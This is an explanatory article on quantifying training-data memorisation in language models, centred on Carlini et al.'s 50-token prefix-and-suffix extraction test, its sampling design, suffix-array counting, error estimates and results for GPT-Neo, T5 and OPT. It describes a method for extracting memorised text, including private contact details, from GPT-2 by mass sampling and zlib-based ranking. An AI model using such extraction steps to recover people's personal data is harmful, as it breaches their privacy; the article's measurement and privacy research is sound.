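# Quantifying memorisation in language models: the Carlini et al. test and its use in measuring training-data recall

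## Memorisation and extraction in language models

Language models memorise some of their training text and sometimes write out passages of it word for word. By 2021, researchers could show that this happened, but they had only a rough idea of how much text models memorised. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) proposed measuring it by giving a model the start of a passage from its training data and checking whether it writes the next 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) exactly as in the original. Model developers now run versions of this test on their own releases, and other researchers have adapted it to copyrighted books and to the benchmarks used to compare models.

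### From probabilities to text

A language model takes some text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Tokens are the units of text that the model processes and generates. A common word is usually one token, a rare word may take several, and punctuation marks have separate tokens. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) gives the example of a model trained on fairy tales, for which the most probable token after "once upon a" is very likely "time".

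The probabilities come from training. Developers feed the model a large body of text, the training data, and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) to raise the probability of the token that comes next in that text. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it, so training also raises the probability of passages in the training data.

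To generate text, a program uses a decoding rule to pick one token from the model's probabilities, adds the token to the text so far, and runs the model again. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, takes the most probable token at every step, so the same prompt always gives the same output. Most products instead use sampling, which draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, often from a shortlist of the most probable tokens.

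The choice of decoding method strongly affects how much memorisation a test detects. Suppose a model gives probability 0.9 to each correct token of a 50-token passage. Greedy decoding will reproduce the passage every time, because the correct token is always the most probable. Plain sampling will reproduce it only about once in 200 attempts, since 0.9^50 is roughly 0.005.

### Memorisation, extraction and generalisation

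A language model does not look up stored documents when it generates text, but its training objective partly explains how it can contain them. A model that gave probability 1 to every correct next token in its training data would score perfectly on that data, and it would have memorised all of it.

Real models are far too small to store copies of all their training text. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) cite a model with 8 billion parameters, about 32 GB on disk, trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 7,000 GB. From experiments on much smaller models, they estimate that a GPT-type model can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that held for the larger model, its total capacity would be under 4 GB, around a two-thousandth of the raw size of its training text. Most of what such a model learns from its data must therefore be stored in a more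 compact form than copies.

Some of what a language model stores is copied from its training data. Cooper and Grimmelmann say that a model has memorised a piece of training data when someone could reconstruct from the model, by any means, a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. On this definition, memorisation is a property of the model's weights and is fixed once training ends. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, call the term unfortunate because it invites comparison with a student cramming for an exam. They insist that it is a technical label and not a metaphor.

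Extraction happens after memorisation, when someone prompts the model and it outputs the passage. Researchers mostly study memorisation by attempting extraction, because they cannot read a passage off billions of weights. But Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* that a model's weights may encode a sequence that no prompt reliably produces. A failed extraction is therefore weak evidence that the model has not memorised the passage.

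A successful extraction can also mislead, because models can generalise and predict text that was never in their training data. Morris and colleagues describe a training passage that asks for 2 to the power of 100 and gives the 31-digit answer. A model that completes the passage correctly may have memorised the answer or calculated it. When Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues asked a chat model to repeat passages placed in the prompt, it repeated training text and new text at equal rates, so the repetition was not evidence of memorisation. Extraction is good evidence of memorisation only when the output is too long and too specific for the model to have predicted it without having memorised it.

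### Why researchers measure it

Most early work on memorisation came from privacy research. A model trained on private email could reveal one person's details to another, and even public information can do harm when it appears outside the setting where its owner shared it. Copyright became a concern later and now drives much of the interest. Lemley and Cooper count more than a hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI, and courts in Germany and England have reached opposite conclusions on whether a model contains copies of the works used to train it.

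In their 2022 paper, Carlini and colleagues give another reason to measure memorisation. The text that models memorise most easily is often repetitive and of low quality, so memorisation can be a symptom of badly cleaned data. They also raise a fairness concern, since models memorise some people's text and not others'. A further use, which they do not list, is checking whether test scores can be trusted. If a benchmark's questions and answers were in the training data, a model can score well by recall, and its score is then weak evidence of its ability on new problems.

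### What was known before 2022

In *The Secret Sharer*, an early demonstration of memorisation, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added one sentence containing a social security number to 5 MB of financial news and trained a model of about 600,000 parameters on the result. The model was much smaller than the data, so it could not have memorised the whole dataset, and the researchers stopped training before its performance on new text began to decline. When they entered the sentence up to the first few digits of the number, the model output the rest.

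One could still doubt that memorisation mattered for large models. Many researchers associated it with overfitting, where a model does markedly better on its training data than on new text. Large models showed hardly any such gap, because developers trained them on huge datasets for only a few passes.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, tested that assumption on GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI had trained on 40 GB of web pages. GPT-2's error on its training data was only about 10% below its error on new text. OpenAI had released the model but not the data, so the researchers had to work as an outside attacker would:

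1. They had GPT-2 generate 600,000 samples of 256 tokens each. Some started from an empty prompt, others from a few words of web text.
2. They ranked the samples by signs of memorisation. High probability alone was a poor sign, because GPT-2 also gives high probability to dull text such as one phrase repeated over and over. A better one was a mismatch with zlib, an ordinary file-compression program: text that compresses badly, yet gets high probability from GPT-2, is suspicious.
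3. They selected 1,800 samples from near the top of the rankings and searched for each on Google by hand. OpenAI then checked the samples against the training data.

The search found 604 distinct memorised passages. With the best combination of prompt and ranking, 67% of the selected samples were memorised. Much of the memorised text was news, log files and licences, but 32 passages contained contact details, half of them belonging to private individuals. One memorised passage was a random string of 87 characters that occurred ten times in a single web page and nowhere else in the training data. The absence of overfitting had been falsely reassuring, because overfitting is measured as an average over the whole dataset, and a model with a good average can still reproduce particular passages exactly.

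The study also suggested that model size and repetition in the training data may affect memorisation. Among a small set of web links that occurred different numbers of times in the data, the largest version of GPT-2 reproduced every link that occurred at least 33 times, while the smallest version, given the same prompt, reproduced none. The study could not measure these effects because it tested so few links, all from one document.

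The count of 604 memorised examples is close to useless as an estimate of how much GPT-2 had memorised, and Carlini and colleagues called it an extremely loose lower bound. They had inspected only 1,800 of 600,000 samples, and a longer search would have found more. They also had to guess at prompts, and nobody knew how many other passages slightly better prompts would have extracted. Under greedy decoding, GPT-2 continued "3.14159" with 25 correct digits of pi, but it produced 799 when the prompt was "pi is 3.14159".

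Later papers disagree on how to express the result as a percentage. The 2022 paper gives 0.00000015% of the dataset, while *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) gives about 0.00001%, nearly seventy times as much. Measured by length, the upper limit is higher still, since 604 passages of up to 256 tokens come to under a megabyte, or less than 0.003% of 40 GB. All of these figures depend more on how hard the researchers searched than on how much the model had memorised. Nasr and colleagues concluded that attacks of this kind were already extracting much more training text than anyone could confirm by hand, and that this checking had been the main bottleneck.

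### Four other ways to define memorisation

Researchers had several definitions to hand by 2022, and Carlini and colleagues passed over all of them, mostly for practical reasons.

**Exposure** comes from *The Secret Sharer*. The tester plants a made-up secret, called a canary, in the training data: for instance "The random number is" followed by nine random digits. After training, the tester ranks all the numbers that could have filled the blank by the probability the model gives them. Then

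exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank of the planted one).

With a billion possible numbers, a canary ranked first has an exposure of about 30, and one ranked in the middle has an exposure of 1. Exposure can detect traces of memorisation that prompting misses. In one experiment the planted number ranked first out of a billion, but greedy decoding from "The random number is" would have missed it, because the model's most probable next digit was 0 and the canary began with 2. Researchers still use exposure for this sensitivity, as in *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), a study of canaries planted during fine-tuning (a later, smaller round of training). The objection in the 2022 paper is that measuring exposure takes thousands of generations per sequence and works only for specially constructed examples. Researchers therefore cannot use it to measure how much ordinary text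 a model has memorised.

The GPT-2 study uses a definition called **k-eidetic memorisation**. A string qualifies if some prompt makes the model produce it and it occurs in at most k training documents. Memorisation is more worrying when k is small, since reciting a phone number found on one page can do harm, unlike reciting a software licence found on thousands. The definition suits an attacker who has no access to the training data and is looking for rare secrets. Carlini and colleagues found it less useful for tightly estimating the total amount of memorisation, which they meant to do by prompting with the training data itself. Ishihara's 2023 survey, *Training Data Extraction From Pre-trained Language Models*, classes their 2022 definition as a variation on k-eidetic memorisation.

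**Counterfactual memorisation** compares models trained with a given document against models trained without it. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define a document's score as the difference in average accuracy between the two groups when they predict its tokens. Text that any competent model could predict scores close to zero, which separates memorisation from generalisation. Text with many near-copies in the data also scores close to zero, because leaving out one copy changes little. In their news dataset, an old press release in capital letters scored 0.65, while a stock-market notice written from a template scored 0.04. The low scores for repeated text make the measure a poor guide to extraction, since a model may well recite a text that occurs a thousand times even though no single copy is responsible. The measure also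 requires training many models. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 for each dataset, each with about 112 million parameters, which would be impractical for a model thousands of times larger.

**Differential privacy** is a mathematical guarantee that removing any one example from the training data would barely change the resulting model. Developers obtain it by limiting the influence of each example and adding noise during training, which takes more computing time and usually lowers the model's quality. The guarantee covers examples one at a time, so it is weak for text that occurs in many of them. It is also of little help in measuring a model trained in the ordinary way, because estimating how far such a model falls short of the guarantee means training hundreds or thousands of copies. Differential privacy has become more practical as a defence. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a version of Google's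 Gemma model trained with it. In a test on about a million training passages, the developers detected no memorisation in this version, whereas every Gemma model trained without differential privacy showed some.

Carlini and colleagues wanted a test that would work on a large model someone else had already trained, using ordinary passages. By 2022, the developers of some capable models had published the training data as well as the weights. Researchers could take prompts directly from the data and have a program check the outputs against it, which removed both obstacles of the GPT-2 study. This made it feasible to estimate what fraction of its training set a given model can reproduce.

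## The prefix-and-suffix test and how its sample is drawn

Carlini and colleagues began with a definition of what it means for a model to give up a piece of its training text. A string *s* is extractable with *k* tokens of context if there is some string *p* such that:

- *p* is *k* tokens long;
- *p* followed immediately by *s* occurs in the model's training data; and
- the model produces *s* when someone prompts it with *p* and decodes greedily.

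This is Definition 3.1 in the paper, which the researchers presented in 2023 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. In their example, the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789". If someone gives the model the first four words and its most likely continuation is "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context. (The example counts words for simplicity, but the experiments count tokens.) If the model writes a different number, a longer prefix that includes the previous sentence might still produce the correct one. An extraction rate therefore means little without the prompt length.

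The GPT-2 study's definition accepted any prompt, so a model that followed the instruction "Repeat the following sentence" would have made every sentence extractable. The researchers dealt with this by using only short prompts. Definition 3.1 excludes almost all such cases because it requires *p* and *s* to occur together in the training data, so the instruction would have to appear there followed by the answer.

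When training text repeats itself, a model can still complete it by copying from the prompt. One prompt in the paper's appendix contains a conference announcement followed by the opening words of the same announcement. The smallest model in the study completed it correctly, including the typing error "United Kingdo", which the paper describes as memorised even though it was already in the prompt.

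### One prefix instead of all of them

A string that occurs many times in the training data may have many different prefixes. For example, a clause from a software licence might follow a copyright notice in one file and another clause in the next. Under Definition 3.1, the clause is extractable if any of these prefixes prompts the model to produce it. In the experiments, the researchers draw a passage from one place in the data and try only the prefix found there. Trying the others could only add successes, so the test gives a lower bound on what is extractable under the definition.

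Later researchers have mostly adjusted the definition to match the practice. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) define extraction for a single training example that the tester has already split into a prefix and a suffix, with one query giving a yes or no result. They call this discoverable extraction, which is now the usual name for the test. Cooper and colleagues instead have the tester choose a set of prompts and state what it is. The set might be one natural prefix of 50 tokens, or every natural prefix from the empty string to the longest in the document, with the best score counting.

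In real use, other text often comes before the prefix, and this can change the result. Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, scored the same suffixes with the prefix alone and with an unrelated or loosely related document before it. They used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and judged success by the probability of the suffix, not by greedy decoding. The added document made a few suffixes extractable, but more often it suppressed extraction. Nearly all the changes were in borderline cases, so testing with the prefix alone probably misses few extractable suffixes. Definition 3.1 would not count those suffixes anyway, since the document and the prefix do not occur together in the training data.

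### Running the test

Most of the experiments used GPT-Neo, a family of four models from the research group EleutherAI with between 125 million and 6 billion parameters. Their training data was the Pile, a public collection of about 800 GB of books, web pages, code and other text. For a passage of *L* tokens from the Pile, the procedure is:

1. Split the passage into a prefix, the first *L* − 50 tokens, and a suffix, the last 50.
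2. Give the model the prefix as its prompt, with nothing else.
3. Generate 50 tokens by greedy decoding.
4. Compare them with the true suffix. The passage counts as extractable only if all 50 tokens are identical.
5. Repeat for every passage in the sample and divide the number of successes by the number of passages.

A 200-token passage, for example, gives a 150-token prompt and a 50-token suffix. The last step gives the extraction rate.

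The model succeeds only if it ranks the true token first at each of 50 positions in a row, so some failed outputs are almost correct. Carlini and colleagues list passages that the 6-billion-parameter model failed to reproduce even though they occur thousands of times in the Pile, and in many of these the output differs from the original only in unimportant characters. A model also fails if it outputs a different training passage that begins with the same prefix. The count of successes rose when the researchers accepted a match anywhere in the dataset, and also when they replaced greedy decoding with beam search, which looks for a more probable sequence overall.

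Carlini et al. chose greedy decoding to find as much memorised text as possible, since random sampling tends to produce more novel text. Greedy decoding also takes little compute, because one attempt per passage is enough.

The shortest passages in one of the samples are 50 tokens long, which makes little sense as written because it leaves no tokens for the prompt. With an empty prompt, greedy decoding gives the same 50 tokens every time, so almost every passage of this length must fail regardless of what the model has memorised. The useful prompts in that sample run from 50 to 450 tokens.

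### Why 50 tokens

In the Pile, 50 tokens average 127 characters or 25 words, which is longer than a typical English sentence. Cooper and colleagues put 50 tokens at about 37 words. The Pile's figure is probably lower because it contains so much code.

Four of the paper's six authors had used a 50-token threshold in earlier work on duplicate text. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) needed to decide how long a match between two documents must be before they could safely call it a copy. For each length, they computed the probability that a stretch of text has an exact match elsewhere in the dataset. Matches of under 10 tokens were common, and the curve bent sharply at about 10 tokens. They then inspected 25-token matches by hand, found no false positives, and doubled the length to 50 to leave a wide margin.

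That is good evidence that long matches between documents are not coincidences. It is weaker evidence about the output of a language model, which might predict 50 tokens correctly without having seen them. Cooper and colleagues tested this possibility with OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries that predate the end of the model's training data and 5,000 from later entries, and gave the model a 50-token prefix from each. When they asked for the next 10 tokens, the model reproduced 7.5% of the earlier passages, and the false-positive rate they set from the later ones was 1.8%. When they asked for 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%. The 0.04% came from a single later passage, whose text turned out to be in the training data.

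A model very rarely matches 50 tokens of encyclopedia prose by prediction alone. Stock phrases and lists of numbers are easier to predict, so Carlini and colleagues also gave their prompts to GPT-2, which was not trained on the Pile.

Because the suffix is long, the test cannot detect short secrets on their own. The phone number in the paper's example would count only if the model reproduced it together with dozens of neighbouring tokens, so a model that got the number right and the next sentence wrong would fail. The test measures how often a model reproduces a sentence or more of its training data, and a low rate does not show that names, numbers and passwords are safe.

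A 50-token prefix with a 50-token suffix is still the common setting in extraction research, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026).

### Why the researchers took a sample

Ideally, Carlini and colleagues would have tested every passage in the Pile, but they estimated that this would take over 30 GPU-years. They based the estimate on the speed of the 6-billion-parameter model, which generated about one 100-token sequence per second on a V100, a data-centre GPU of the time.

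This seems to be an underestimate, judging by the paper's other figures. At 127 characters per 50 tokens, 800 GB is roughly 315 billion tokens, or 3.15 billion non-overlapping passages of 100 tokens. Testing these at one per second would take about 100 GPU-years. A complete census would require testing a passage starting at every token, which would take about 100 times as long.

Faster hardware has not solved the problem, because the models and their training sets have grown too. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) estimate that running a full training set through a model once takes about a third as much computation as training it. To cover every training sequence of EleutherAI's Pythia models, they had to limit the test to the first 64 of each sequence's 2,048 tokens, with a 32-token prompt and a 32-token suffix.

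Carlini and colleagues instead tested random subsets of about 50,000 passages, which took a few hours. Such a subset is at most 0.02% of the Pile, but the precision of a random sample depends on how many passages it contains and hardly at all on what fraction of the dataset they make up.

The researchers drew two kinds of sample because they could not use a single sample of this size to measure both how much of the Pile a model can reproduce and how that amount changes with repetition and prompt length.

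### The uniform sample

In a uniform sample, every passage in the training data has the same chance of selection, so the extraction rate estimates the share of all training passages of that length that the model can complete. The paper's best-known figure, that the 6-billion-parameter model memorised at least 1% of the Pile, comes from a uniform sample.

The paper gives the size of this sample as 50,000 passages when describing the method, but as 100,000 when reporting the results, with lengths of 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 tokens. Either number is large enough for the purpose. Satvaty and colleagues describe uniform sampling as standard practice, and drew 50,000 passages this way from the web pages in the Pile.

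Uniform selection treats each copy of a text separately, so a licence that occurs 10,000 times in the training data has 10,000 chances of entering the sample. If the model can recite the licence, every sampled copy counts towards the extraction rate. A model with an extraction rate of 1% may therefore have memorised much less than 1% of the distinct texts in its training data, since the texts that models recite most easily tend to be the ones with many copies.

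A uniform sample would contain very few passages from any particular level of heavy repetition, so it could not show how extraction changes from one level to the next. In C4, a dataset of about 360 million web documents, Lee and colleagues found 1.8 million groups of near-duplicates with just two members and only 280 with more than 5,000. Very long passages are also rare, so a uniform sample would contain few of them.

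A uniform sample is good for estimating averages but can easily miss rare or extreme cases. If a kind of text makes up one part in 50,000 of the Pile, or about 6 million tokens, the chance that a uniform sample of 50,000 contains none of it is (1 − 1/50,000)^50,000, or about 37%. *Skewed Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same difficulty with extreme cases. In a sample of 455 passages, the longest match was more likely to have a length of 8 than the true maximum of 16.

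### The duplication-normalised sample

To study repetition, Carlini and colleagues over-represented repeated text in their sample. They sorted passages into bands by duplication count, the number of times a passage occurs in the training data, and drew the same number from each band. For every length from 50 to 500 tokens in steps of 50, and for every whole number *n*, they took 1,000 passages that occur between 2^(n/4) and 2^((n+1)/4) times, increasing *n* until a band had fewer than 1,000 passages. This gave about 50,000 passages for each length, or 500,000 in all.

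| n | Lower limit, 2^(n/4) | Upper limit, 2^((n+1)/4) | Duplication counts in the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2.4 | 2 |
| 11 | 6.7 | 8 | 7 and 8 |
| 20 | 32 | 38.1 | 32 to 38 |
| 38 | 724.1 | 861.1 | 725 to 861 |

For *n* = 11, the lower limit is 2^2.75, or about 6.7 (the paper rounds this down to 6), and the upper limit is 2^3 = 8. For *n* = 38, the limits are 2^9.5 and 2^9.75, or about 724 and 861. Each upper limit is about 19% above the lower one, so it takes four bands to double the duplication count. The bands widen as the counts grow, which lets 1,000 passages from each cover the range from a few copies to many hundreds.

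This sample gave the researchers equally good data on passages that occur 7 or 8 times and passages that occur about 800 times, so they could compare the two. They could also compare models, since each model was tested on the same passages.

**Extraction rates from this sample do not estimate the share of the training set that a model can complete.** Passages with 800 copies are rare in the Pile, but the sample gives the band around 800 the same weight as the band around 7. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model can complete 1% of rarely repeated passages, 10% of moderately repeated ones and 60% of heavily repeated ones, and that these groups make up 98%, 1.9% and 0.1% of the training data. The true extraction rate is 0.98 × 1% + 0.019 × 10% + 0.001 × 60%, or about 1.2%. A sample with equal numbers from each group would give the average of the three rates, almost 24%.

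The actual results differ in a similar way. The GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters completed about 40% of the normalised sample, while the largest model, with 6 billion, completed only 7% of the uniform sample's 1,000-token passages, even when prompted with 950 tokens. Carlini and colleagues say the absolute level in the normalised sample is not particularly important, because it depends on how many bands they included and would rise if they added more at the top. The 40% figure is therefore not the proportion of training data that the model has memorised.

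One could convert the band rates into a share of the training set by weighting each band by the amount of training text in it, as in the invented example. Carlini and colleagues instead drew the uniform sample, which gives that share directly.

### Finding repeated passages with a suffix array

The normalised sample requires knowing how often passages occur in 800 GB of text. The researchers counted them using a suffix array, a kind of sorted index, with a method from Lee and colleagues, because searching the whole dataset thousands of times would be far too slow.

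A suffix, in this setting, is everything from a given position to the end of the text, and has nothing to do with the 50-token suffix of the test. To build the array, a program takes the suffix that begins at each position, sorts all of them alphabetically, and stores the list of starting positions. Here is the result for a ten-character string, "abcabdabcd":

| Entry | Starting position | Text from there to the end | First two characters |
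|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | abcabdabcd | ab |
| 2 | 7 | abcd | ab |
| 3 | 4 | abdabcd | ab |
| 4 | 2 | bcabdabcd | bc |
| 5 | 8 | bcd | bc |
| 6 | 5 | bdabcd | bd |
| 7 | 3 | cabdabcd | ca |
| 8 | 9 | cd | cd |
| 9 | 10 | d | (only one left) |
| 10 | 6 | dabcd | da |

The suffix array is the second column: 1, 7, 4, 2, 8, 5, 3, 9, 10, 6. Sorting has brought all the copies of any string together. The three copies of "ab" begin at positions 1, 4 and 7 of the text, and these are the first three entries of the array.

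A program finds every two-character string that occurs between *N* and *M* times by reading down the list once and counting consecutive entries that start with the same two characters. With *N* = 2 and *M* = 3, it finds "ab", which occurs three times, and "bc", which occurs twice. With *N* = *M* = 2, it finds only "bc". For the Pile, the program does the same with the first 50, 100 or 500 tokens of each entry. The work grows in proportion to the size of the dataset, whereas the work of comparing every pair of passages would grow with the square of that size.

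Carlini and colleagues describe a shortcut that avoids measuring whole runs. The program compares entry *j* with entries *j* + *N* and *j* + *M*, and accepts the passage if it matches at the first but not the second. This works only when entry *j* is the first of its run, a condition that the paper's appendix does not state. Otherwise the program would count the end of a long run as a short run, and some heavily repeated passages would end up in the bands for lightly repeated ones. In the toy string, with *N* = 1 and *M* = 2, entry 2 matches entry 3 but not entry 4, so the program would conclude that "ab" occurs at most twice, although it occurs three times. Checking that entry *j* − 1 is different removes the error.

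Building the array takes substantial computation, though much less than training a model. For the 350 GB of C4, Lee and colleagues needed just under 12 hours on a machine with 96 processor cores, and the array took up 1.5 TB. Finding and removing the duplicates then took less than an hour. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) adapted the same code in *Infini-gram* to index the Pile and three other public datasets, 5 trillion tokens in total. To count a string, their program finds the first and last entries that begin with it and works out how many entries lie between. This takes less than 20 milliseconds on average for a dataset of 1.4 trillion tokens, so duplication counts are now easy to look up in any indexed dataset.

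The counts include only exact copies. Lee and colleagues found that much of the near-duplicate text on the web comes from templates, such as flight advertisements that are identical except for the cities and dates. Each version may have a duplication count of 1 even though the template appears thousands of times in the training data.

The count also applies to the whole passage, prefix and suffix together. A 500-token passage that occurs 7 times may end with 50 tokens of licence text that occur many thousands of times elsewhere. A suffix can therefore be common in the training data even when its passage is in a low band.

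### How precise the rates are

An extraction rate from a random sample has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / m),

where *p* is the rate and *m* is the number of passages. For one band of 1,000 passages at a rate of 50%, this is √(0.25 / 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. For a uniform sample of 50,000 at a rate of 1%, it is √(0.0099 / 50,000), or about 0.04 percentage points. In about 95% of samples, the result will be within two standard errors of the true rate.

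| Sample | Passages | Rate | Standard error (percentage points) | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One band | 1,000 | 50% | 1.6 | 47% to 53% |
| One band | 1,000 | 1% | 0.3 | 0.4% to 1.6% |
| Uniform | 50,000 | 1% | 0.04 | 0.91% to 1.09% |
| Uniform | 100,000 | 1% | 0.03 | 0.94% to 1.06% |

The uniform sample is easily large enough to distinguish 1% from 2%, whichever of the two sample sizes given in the paper is correct. Smaller samples leave more relative uncertainty when memorisation is rare. For example, Cooper and colleagues measured a rate of 0.74% on 5,000 Wikipedia passages, based on 37 successes, and the 95% range is roughly 0.5% to 1%.

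The bands are precise enough to show a broad trend but not small differences between neighbouring bands. The difference between two bands near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a gap of 3 or 4 points could easily be chance. Comparisons between models over the whole normalised sample are much more precise, because they use up to 500,000 passages.

These calculations assume that the passages are independent, which is doubtful for the highest bands. A document of 1,000 tokens that occurs 800 times contains 501 overlapping passages of 500 tokens, and all of them may fall in the same band. A thousand passages from that band could therefore come from a handful of documents, and the model will tend to succeed or fail on all the passages from the same document. The real uncertainty would then be larger than 1.6 points, perhaps several times larger. When Carlini and colleagues repeated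 the experiment on another family of models, one band gave a surprisingly high rate, and they found that most of its passages were mainly blank space.

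## The effect of model size

Larger models can complete more of their training data than smaller ones. Carlini and colleagues showed this by running the duplication-normalised sample through the four GPT-Neo models, which have 125 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion and 6 billion parameters. They left out a 20-billion-parameter version because its developers used a different training set-up and tokeniser. The extraction rate rose by about 19 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. The four results fall almost exactly on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of model size (R² = 99.8%).

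### Which passages the larger models add

The paper's appendix counts how many passages each model memorised and how far the models overlap:

| Model | Passages memorised | Memorised by this model but not the 6B | Memorised by the 6B but not this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 4,812 | 293 | 10,273 |
| 1.3B | 10,391 | 1,001 | 5,402 |
| 2.7B | 12,148 | 1,426 | 4,070 |
| 6B | 14,792 | – | – |

The largest model has 48 times as many parameters as the smallest and memorised about three times as many passages. It also memorised all but 293 (6%) of the 4,812 passages that the smallest model memorised.

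Some of those 293 passages were also memorised by one of the middle two models. Carlini and colleagues found 35 passages that only the smallest model had memorised and 2,860 that only the largest had, after excluding cases where another model had output a different training passage from the same prompt. Most of the smallest model's successes were trivial. The larger models failed on the conference announcement mentioned earlier because they tried to correct its typing error, and in another case their output differed from a software licence only in the position of an asterisk.

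All four models could reproduce licences, cookie notices and standard pieces of code. The passages that only the largest could complete include more ordinary prose. One prompt comes from a page of quotations and breaks off after "A new idea is first". The 6-billion-parameter model finished the quotation and attributed it to William James, as in the Pile. The 2.7-billion-parameter model began correctly, then changed the ending and attributed it to George Bernard Shaw. The 1.3-billion-parameter model produced a different saying under the name of Thomas Paine, and the smallest repeated "to be a man of principle" until it ran out of tokens. When the smaller models failed, they usually produced grammatical text that stayed on topic but had the wrong content.

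### The GPT-2 baseline

Larger models might complete more passages simply because they are better at predicting text. To check this, Carlini and colleagues ran the test on GPT-2 models, which were not trained on the Pile. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for the GPT-Neo model of similar size (1.3 billion parameters), and GPT-2's rate hardly grew with model size. Most of the passages it completed were number sequences, repeated tokens or common phrases.

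Prediction alone cannot explain the size effect, because GPT-2 did worse than GPT-Neo, and larger versions of GPT-2 did not do clearly better than smaller ones.

The baseline is less useful for working out exactly how much of the 40% is memorisation, because differences between the training data of GPT-2 and GPT-Neo could bias the comparison in either direction. GPT-2 had probably seen some of the test passages. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2026) lists OWT2 as part of the Pile, and OWT2 is an imitation of GPT-2's own training set. The 2020 extraction study also found licences and log files among the text that GPT-2 had memorised. The 6% would then overestimate how much of the sample is predictable. But the Pile also contains a lot of code, so a model trained on it should predict unseen code better than GPT-2 does, which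 would make 6% too low. A better control would be unseen text from the same sources as the test passages, as Cooper and colleagues recommend. Even if the true figure were 12% or 18%, prediction would explain less than half of GPT-Neo's 40%.

Better prediction seems to account for part of the growth. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) describes a stricter count that discounts suffixes a model could have produced without memorising them. This count also rises with model size, but it is generally a smaller share of all extracted sequences in larger models. Raw extraction rates therefore probably overstate how fast memorisation grows with model size.

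### Testing the fit

At 19 points per tenfold increase, doubling a model's size adds 19 × log₁₀ 2, or about 5.7 points. A line with this slope through 40% at 1.3 billion parameters gives about 21% for the smallest model and 53% for the largest.

The line cannot continue indefinitely, because it reaches 100% at about 1.9 trillion parameters and falls below zero for models with fewer than about 10 million. Carlini and colleagues noted in 2022 that the largest models already had more than 200 times as many parameters as their 6-billion-parameter model. At that size, the line would give about 96%. An ordinary model seems very unlikely to recite nearly all of a sample in which many passages occur only a few times in the training data.

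The straight line has an R² of 99.8%, but four data points are too few to distinguish it from other curves that fit almost as well. For example, an S-shaped (logistic) curve that agrees with the line at 125 million and 6 billion parameters stays within two percentage points of it at 1.3 and 2.7 billion. Above 6 billion, the curve levels off and gives about 90% where the line gives 100%.

The models also differ in more than size. The largest is a separate release called GPT-J, and Biderman and colleagues point out that the training data varied slightly across the GPT-Neo family. The experiment is good evidence that extraction increases substantially between 125 million and 6 billion parameters. It provides little information about the shape of the curve and is not a sound basis for forecasting the extraction rate of a much larger model.

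### How much of the Pile is extractable

The increase is much smaller in the uniform sample. The 6-billion-parameter model completed 7% of 1,000-token passages and the 125-million-parameter model completed 4%, a difference of less than 2 percentage points per tenfold increase in size. GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, completed 2%. If 2% is a fair estimate of the share of passages that are predictable, the larger GPT-Neo model memorised about 5% of these passages and the smaller about 2%.

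The paper's main estimate, that at least 1% of the Pile is memorised, is based on all the uniform-sample results and excludes passages that GPT-2 XL could also complete. Carlini and colleagues do not show the calculation. The estimate seems low compared with the 5-point gap for 1,000-token passages, but extraction rates are lower with shorter prompts.

A model with 6 billion parameters can memorise one per cent of the Pile, about 8 GB of text, even though it can store only about 2.7 GB at the 3.6 bits per parameter estimated by Morris and colleagues. This is possible because the 8 GB counts every copy of a repeated text, while the model needs to store the text only once. The licences and standard code that make up much of the memorised text also compress well.

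### Replications on T5 and OPT

Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other model families. As they expected, larger models memorised more in both, but both families had far lower memorisation rates than GPT-Neo.

T5 is a family of Google models with between 77 million and 11 billion parameters, trained on the web dataset C4. The models learn by restoring the 15% of tokens that the training program removes from each passage. This task has no prefix or suffix, so the researchers instead counted a passage as memorised if the model restored every missing token, which means 30 tokens in a 200-token passage. They tried only one random set of gaps per passage, which adds some noise, but this has little effect on an average over 50,000 passages.

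Of passages that occur 100 times in the training data, the 3-billion-parameter T5 model memorised 3.5%. The 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model memorised 53.6% when prompted with 150 tokens. These figures do not show that gap-filling itself reduces memorisation, because the two models also differ in their training data and in the test they had to pass. (T5's results also varied irregularly with repetition, unlike GPT-Neo's.)

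Extraction rose with size in much the same way for OPT, a family of models from Meta, but the rates were orders of magnitude lower than for GPT-Neo. The gap was surprising because OPT models also generate text from left to right, and their training data overlaps heavily with the Pile. The researchers tested versions with 125 million to 66 billion parameters, as they could not get access to the 175-billion-parameter version. Even the 66-billion-parameter model reproduced less of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo, which is about 500 times smaller.

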